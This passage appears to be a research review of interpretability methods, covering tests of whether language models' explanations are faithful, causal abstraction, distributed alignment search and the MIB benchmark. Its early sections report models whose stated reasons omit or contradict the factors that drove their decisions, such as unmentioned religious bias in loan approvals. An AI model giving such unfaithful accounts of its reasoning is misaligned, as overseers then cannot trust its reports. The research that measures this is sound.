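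Arcuschin and colleagues use a stricter test of influence. They report a hidden bias only if a concept shifts decisions significantly in one direction and the model cites it in at most 30 percent of the cases where the decision changed. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often for applicants who belonged to a minority religion, and cited religion in 12 percent of the changed decisions. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one and as outweighed by good credit in the other. A third of the reported biases have 95 percent intervals that include zero, so some may not be real. Models also often cited the concept that influenced them, which was the reason for excluding 83 percent of the combinations of model and concept that did not count as hidden biases.

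### When explanations help to predict a model

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, object that changing one concept at a time misses how concepts work together, and that automatic edits can produce impossible cases, such as medically inconsistent patients. They use real records instead, and pair each case with another that differs in at most two features. A second model guesses how the first will answer the new case, once with the first model's explanation of its original answer and once without. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

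(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the guesses are right 70 percent of the time without the explanation and 79 percent with it, the score is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. A model's own explanations helped more than those of other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that models have some information about themselves that an outside observer lacks.

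For 5 to 15 percent of explanations, all five models that guessed the answer to the new case got it wrong. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue and gave the principle of not taking active measures as its reason. With the genders reversed, it swerved into the men.

These findings are compatible with those of Matton and colleagues. An explanation can improve predictions on average by naming the main medical or financial reasons, and still omit a concept that changes a few close decisions. The two tests also have different weaknesses. In the prediction test, if two features change at once, a reader cannot tell from a wrong guess which one the explanation misrepresented. A correct guess may also come from a rule based on features that are merely correlated with those the model used, since features are correlated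 in real records.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), explanations helped both people and language models predict answers, but how much they helped depended on how the researchers had built the altered questions. People also became more confident, which is a risk when an explanation is misleading.

Developers can also train on such measurements. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) inserts a factor into a prompt and rewards the model for mentioning the factor if and only if it changed the decision, so a model cannot succeed by listing everything in the prompt. But if any rewording of the prompt would have changed the decision, the model learns to cite a factor that had no special influence.

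## Interventions inside the network

Changing an applicant's gender in the text and rerunning the model shows whether gender affects the output, but not which internal steps carry the effect. To find those steps, researchers study a network's activations, the numbers it computes in each layer between input and output. They can record any activation and overwrite it during a run.

### Information that is present but unused

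Overwriting a unit's activation tests whether the network uses it, which recording activations alone cannot show. Suppose a small network adds three numbers, a, b and c. One unit computes a + b, and a later unit adds c to the result. A spare unit also computes a + b, but no other unit uses its output. A probe, a simple model trained to predict some quantity from activations, would recover a + b equally well from either unit. However, only overwriting the first unit would change the network's answer.

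In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) studied GPT-2 small, an early language model with 124 million parameters, on a task called indirect object identification. The model reads an unfinished sentence, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to", and should continue with "Anna". Munigety trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the model's activations as combinations of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Fifteen of these features responded strongly to particular names, but with all fifteen switched off, the model still answered 98 percent of prompts correctly.

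Switching off one of these features lowered the model's preference for the matching name by 0.7 logits (the units of the model's raw scores), compared with an average lead of 3.73 logits for the correct name. If each feature mainly concerns its own name, only one or two of the fifteen matter for any given prompt. But the features that responded most selectively to a name tended to affect the output less (a correlation of −0.56). This result comes from one small model and one task, but it shows that choosing features by their selectivity can miss the ones that most affect the output.

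### Swapping values between runs

Benchmarks change activations and measure the effect on the output. Most copy activations from a run on one input into a run on another. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) prefer this to inserting zeros or noise because each component then takes only values it would take on some real input.

The theory behind such tests is causal abstraction. A researcher writes down a hypothesis about how the network solves a task, in the form of a small structural causal model, and matches each variable in the hypothesis with a part of the network. The small model is a causal abstraction of the network if intervening on a variable always has the same effect as intervening on the matching part. If τ translates states of the network, and interventions on it, into the terms of the small model, the condition is

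τ(network after intervention i) = small model after intervention τ(i)

The alignment, which matches variables to parts of the network, matters as much as the agreement. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that two models' agreement under corresponding interventions may not show where the network represents each variable.

For the network that adds three numbers, the hypothesis might be that it computes (a + b) + c. An interchange intervention tests this in three steps:

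1. Run the network on 4 + 5 + 6 and record the activations at the supposed site of a + b.
2. Run it on 1 + 2 + 3, but overwrite that site with the recorded activations.
3. Compare the output with the prediction of the hypothesis, which is 9 + 3 = 12.

Other outputs would suggest that the site holds something else.

| What the site holds | Output after the swap |
| --- | --- |
| a + b | 9 + 3 = 12 |
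| a only | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| a + b + c | 15 |
| Nothing that the network uses | 6 |
| a and b, stored separately | 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 |

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps, over many pairs of inputs, that give the predicted output.

The last row of the table is a problem for the test, because a site that stores a and b without adding them also passes. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) found such a case in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. They fine-tuned a language model to judge whether one sentence implies another when the two differ in a single word. The swaps supported a variable for the relation between the two words (for example, that being a dog implies being a mammal) with 100 percent accuracy. But the supposed relation could be split into a representation of each word, so the site held the two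 words rather than their relation. In the addition example, a researcher could check for this by trying to swap a alone.

### Distributed alignment search

Early work looked for each variable in its own group of neurons. Geiger and colleagues show why this can fail, using a tiny network that computes "p and q", with 1 for true and 0 for false:

- h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q
- h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q
- The answer is "true" if h₁ + h₂ > 1.8

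The network's output is correct for all four inputs. Suppose a researcher guesses that h₁ holds p. On the input p = 0, q = 1, the researcher replaces h₁ with its value from p = 1, q = 1, which is 0.60. If the guess is correct, the network should now output "true", since both inputs count as 1. But h₁ + h₂ is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network outputs "false".

The swap fails because h₁ mixes p with q. Rotating the axes by 20 degrees separates them, since 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ equals p and 0.94h₂ − 0.34h₁ equals q, apart from rounding. Swapping the first of these new coordinates and rotating back gives h₁ = 0.60 and h₂ = 1.28. The sum is 1.88, and the network outputs "true", as predicted.

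In a real network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance, and a layer may have thousands of dimensions. Distributed alignment search learns the rotation. It starts with a random one, assigns some of the rotated coordinates to the variable, and swaps those coordinates between pairs of inputs. It then adjusts the rotation by gradient descent to bring the outputs closer to the ones the hypothesis predicts. The network's weights don't change. The test then uses swaps that were left out of the search.

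Geiger and colleagues tried this on a network trained to evaluate (w = x) = (y = z), which is true when both pairs are equal or both are unequal. The search found sites for "w = x" and "y = z" with 100 percent interchange intervention accuracy. Unlike the representation of the relation between words, these sites could not be split into representations of the separate inputs.

### MIB: one set of tasks for many methods

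Researchers had tested most methods for locating such sites on tasks and metrics of their own choosing. MIB, short for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compares them on four shared tasks:

- indirect object identification
- addition and subtraction of numbers with up to two digits
- multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, which the prompt itself states
- multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren, from a dataset called ARC

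Four of its five models are ordinary language models: GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The fifth is a network trained to contain a known mechanism. Each input is paired with fixed inputs that supply the activations for the swaps, so every method is tested with the same interventions.

One of the benchmark's two tracks concerns circuits, the sets of components and connections that produce a behaviour. To score a circuit, the benchmark runs it on the original input and gives everything outside it the activations from the partner input. Let m be the model's score for the original answer minus its score for the partner's answer. The circuit's faithfulness is

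f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(whole model) − m(empty))

where "empty" means that every component has the partner's activations. If m is 4 for the whole model, −4 for the empty circuit and 3 for the circuit under test, f is 7/8.

Mueller and colleagues measure f at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1 percent of the connections to all of them, and plot it as a curve. The area under the curve is larger for circuits that do the task well. It can exceed 1, because leaving out components that hinder the task can improve on the whole model. The area between the curve and the line f = 1 is smaller for circuits that behave more like the whole model, including its faults, and its best value is 0. Since the horizontal axis is the share of connections, circuits with under a tenth of them get only a tenth of the weight in either score, which is less than the benchmark's stated aim of concise explanations would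 suggest.

Random circuits scored between 0.68 and 0.75 on the distance from the line, while the best method overall, a version of attribution patching, scored between 0.00 and 0.22. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of swapping each connection, without running the network again for each one. Swapping the connections one by one gives exact effects but did not always produce better circuits, perhaps because the effect of removing several connections together is not the sum of their separate effects. Mueller and colleagues also had to use fewer examples for the exact method because it is slow.

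### Which units hold the variables?

The other track tests how well methods locate a particular variable. For multiple-choice questions, the hypothesis is that the model first computes the position of the right choice and then looks up its letter. Suppose the original question labels its choices A, B, C and D, and the right one is D. A partner question labels its choices P, Q, R and S, and the right one is Q, the second choice. If a method has found the site that stores the position, swapping in the partner question's value there should make the model output B, the second letter of the original question. If the method has instead found the site that stores the answer letter, the model should output Q.

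The table gives interchange intervention accuracy for Llama-3.1 8B in percent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. The country column comes from RAVEL, a task about cities that only this track uses.

| Units that the method swaps | Position, colour questions | Position, science questions | Country of a city | Carried digit in addition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Directions from distributed alignment search | 77 (91) | 74 (84) | 58 (64) | 54 (65) |
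| Selected neurons | 66 (73) | 69 (82) | 53 (59) | 47 (58) |
| Selected principal components | 53 (74) | 72 (83) | 48 (54) | 37 (56) |
| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 58 (65) | 55 (67) | 50 (57) | 38 (55) |
| The whole vector | 46 (68) | 47 (72) | 47 (53) | 35 (45) |

Distributed alignment search did best, and sparse autoencoder features did no better than plain neurons. The search has an advantage because it uses the hypothesis to build its units, while the other methods use it only to choose which units to swap. Mueller and colleagues therefore treat the search as a ceiling for the rest. The comparison between autoencoder features and neurons is fairer, because the same selection procedure chose both. But it covers only variables that a researcher has already named, and many people use sparse autoencoders to look for concepts nobody has thought of.

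Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic in November, also argue for neurons as units of analysis. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, reached a compatible result, finding that the neurons in a model's feed-forward layers form as sparse a set of features as those of sparse autoencoders. MIB uses "neuron" more loosely, for a single number in any internal vector, so its result supports theirs only indirectly.

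The methods scored poorly on the carried digit. On 17 + 25, a model that carries the one should answer 42. If its carry is replaced with the carry from 30 + 47, which is zero, it should answer 32. No method did better than chance on Gemma-2, and Mueller and colleagues see only faint signs of success on Llama-3.1. The low scores don't show whether the hypothesis is wrong or the search was too limited. The models may add in some other way, or they may encode the carry in a form that no rotation can isolate.

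High scores also need careful interpretation. Copying the whole vector in the best layer transferred the answer letter in 99 or 100 percent of cases, but the vector there may already contain the finished answer. If so, the result reveals little about how the model computed it. This track also excludes every item that the model gets wrong, so it can't help explain why a model makes mistakes.

### The BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task

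BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, opened MIB to outside teams. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report eight new methods for finding circuits. One team averaged the scores of several existing methods, and another discarded connections whose estimated effect changed sign when it resampled the data.

Both approaches improved some results. For indirect object identification in GPT-2, the averaging team raised the area under the curve to 2.43, from 2.30 for the best earlier method. Not all the submissions matched the strongest baselines, although Arad and colleagues describe them all as at least comparable. On the colour questions with Llama-3.1, the method that filtered connections had a distance of 0.45 from the whole model's behaviour, compared with 0.09 for a simple earlier method. A third team's method scored 0.57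 on indirect object identification in Qwen-2.5, compared with the best earlier score of 0.01.

Only one team entered the variable track. It made two non-linear versions of distributed alignment search. The simpler one passes the rotated coordinates through a function that squashes large values, and the more powerful one adds a small neural network. The next table gives interchange intervention accuracy for Llama-3.1, with the best layer in brackets.

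| Method | Continent of a city | Country | Language | Carried digit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distributed alignment search | 75 (83) | 58 (64) | 63 (70) | 54 (65) |
| Simpler non-linear version | 84 (89) | 70 (79) | 72 (79) | 53 (65) |
| More powerful version | 83 (89) | 70 (78) | 72 (79) | – |

The gains of 8 to 12 points on the questions about cities are large for this benchmark, but a higher score does not always mean a better account of the network.

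### Any algorithm, any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that it does not. A rotation is one kind of alignment map, a reversible function that re-expresses a layer's activations in new coordinates. They prove that if any reversible function may serve as the map, any algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it, under five assumptions:

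- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for texts.
- Different inputs give different activations in every layer, so no information about the input disappears.
- Every layer has activations that lead to each possible output.
- The network is large enough, and its layers suitably ordered, to fit the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

A network that adds by lookup table shows how this can happen. Suppose it gives every triple (a, b, c) its own arbitrary code and has memorised the answer for each code, so it never adds a and b. A researcher builds a map that decodes the triple and rewrites it as (a + b, a, c). The map is reversible because b is the first coordinate minus the second. For 1 + 2 + 3, the new coordinates are (3, 1, 3). Swapping in the first coordinate from 4 + 5 + 6 gives (9, 1, 3), which the inverse map turns into the code for 1 + 8 + 3. The network then looks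 up the answer, 12. Every swap of this kind gives the output that (a + b) + c predicts, even though only the researcher's map adds a and b.

The theorem shows only that such a map exists, and finding it might be impossible in practice. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained increasingly powerful maps. For the task (w = x) = (y = z), they used a three-layer network with 16 units per layer. With linear maps, accuracy fell markedly in the third layer, which would ordinarily suggest that the network no longer holds the two comparisons there in usable form. With a non-linear map, accuracy was nearly perfect in all three layers. With the most powerful map, accuracy exceeded 80 percent even in an untrained network with random weights, compared with about 50 percent for guessing "yes" or "no".

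They found the same for indirect object identification in Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Non-linear maps matched the algorithm almost perfectly to randomly initialised models of every size tested. These results go further than the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task.

For the hypothesis that the first network simply copies its first input to a later step, accuracy stayed at about 50 percent with every practical map, even though the information seems to be there. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the maps still being too weak. So neither a failed search nor a successful one with a powerful map is enough to establish whether a hypothesis is true.

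### What the non-linear gains show

The gains in the shared task could therefore have come from the map instead of the model. Arad and colleagues raise this possibility themselves and ask for more controls.

Three details make it less likely that the method invents the variable. The more powerful version did no better than the simpler one on the questions about cities, although a method that invents the variable should benefit from extra power. The simpler version also gained nothing on the carried digit, where there was most room to improve. Finally, according to Arad and colleagues, the more powerful version applies its extra network only during training. If the scored swaps use an ordinary rotation, the gain may come from a better search among rotations, and Sutter and colleagues' result would not undermine a gain of that kind.

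None of this evidence is decisive, because the published findings don't include the obvious check of training the same methods on a Llama-3.1 with random weights to see how far the accuracy falls. Until someone runs that check, the gains are evidence of a better way to control the model's answers about cities, but not evidence that the model encodes countries non-linearly.

### Limiting the map and testing it

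One remedy is to allow only linear maps, which rules out the lookup-table trick for arbitrary codes. A common defence of this restriction is that later layers can easily read information that an earlier layer encodes linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model represents non-linearly. This is limited evidence that representations are linear, because by their account much of the research assumes linear maps when looking for variables. They also cite small recurrent networks that store sequences in a clearly non-linear form. A researcher who uses only linear maps will miss anything represented non-linearly, and can't conclude from the results that the representation is linear.

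Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and keep the broad definition, under which a network implements every algorithm that some map can match to it, but they argue that not every such match is explanatory. They think a good explanation should predict what the network does on inputs the researcher has not tried. For example, suppose a child is shown two pairs of pictures and judges whether both pairs match or both don't. If the child uses the rule (w = x) = (y = z), the child should also succeed when the pictures are replaced by arrows. They cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables located with linear maps helped predict whether a model would perform well on changed versions of a task, such as comparing prices in a different currency.

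The choice of test inputs therefore matters. Sutter and colleagues' non-linear maps also worked on unseen examples, as long as these resembled the training examples. Accuracy was low when the test sentences contained only names absent from training. Similarly, a map that has memorised the codes for the numbers 1 to 50 would pass on new sums of those numbers and fail at 51. MIB's private test set for indirect object identification uses new names and objects, so it could detect such a map. However, the team that used non-linear methods did not enter that task.

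Comparing results with those from random networks is another safeguard, and it helps researchers choose the map. The 410-million-parameter Pythia model started to learn indirect object identification after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer non-linear map had near-perfect accuracy before, during and after this learning, so its accuracy does not indicate what the model had learned. A linear map's accuracy rose at roughly the same time as the model's own. A researcher could therefore make the map more powerful only as long as it still fails on an untrained copy of the network.

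Linear maps can also give misleading results, since they sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task. An untrained network is an imperfect control because random weights tend to preserve information about the input, while training can remove it. The two smallest Pythia models in the study were harder to match after training than before. A trained network that scores no higher than its untrained copy may therefore still use the algorithm.

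### Networks with a known algorithm

All these checks are harder to judge because researchers don't know which algorithms ordinary language models use. Some researchers therefore build networks that contain a chosen algorithm. A tool called Tracr converts readable programs directly into transformers, the type of network behind current language models. According to *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), this lets researchers check whether a method recovers the features and algorithm they put in, but the results may not carry over to networks that learned from data.

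*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) trains networks instead of compiling them, which makes them more realistic while keeping the circuits of the Tracr programs. The procedure trains each network so that its internal steps match a chosen causal model and components outside the intended circuit don't affect the output. It also works for larger circuits, such as one for indirect object identification.

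MIB's fifth model is a network of this kind. Because its circuit is known, the benchmark can compute how likely a method is to rank a connection inside the circuit above one outside it. A perfect method scores 1, and guessing should score about 0.5. The table compares this score with the distance measure (0 is best) for two ordinary models on the same task.

| Method | GPT-2, distance | Qwen-2.5, distance | Known circuit, ranking |
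| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact swaps, one connection at a time | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching with partner inputs | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| Attribution patching with average activations | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| Attribution patching, gradients averaged over inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| Attribution patching, gradients averaged over activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |

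The two standards agree on the fifth row but on little else. Exact swaps had the best distance on GPT-2, yet they ranked the connections of the known circuit worse than chance. Replacing activations with their average gave poor circuits for GPT-2 but the second-best ranking for the known circuit. This is partly because the distance measure itself replaces activations with those from partner inputs, which favours methods that do the same. The ranking does not favour these methods, but it comes from a single small network, and random guesses scored 0.44, which suggests that differences of a few hundredths mean little.

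The training procedure also makes these networks unusual. Gupta and colleagues put each step of the algorithm in a designated place and suppress the effect of everything else, while a network that learns freely may spread one variable over many components and use several mechanisms at once. Their networks therefore lack complications such as Munigety's name features, which affected GPT-2's answers without being necessary for them. This makes a known circuit an easier test than a freely trained network. Users of a method that fails on a known circuit should explain the failure, but success there doesn't show that the method will work on freely trained networks.
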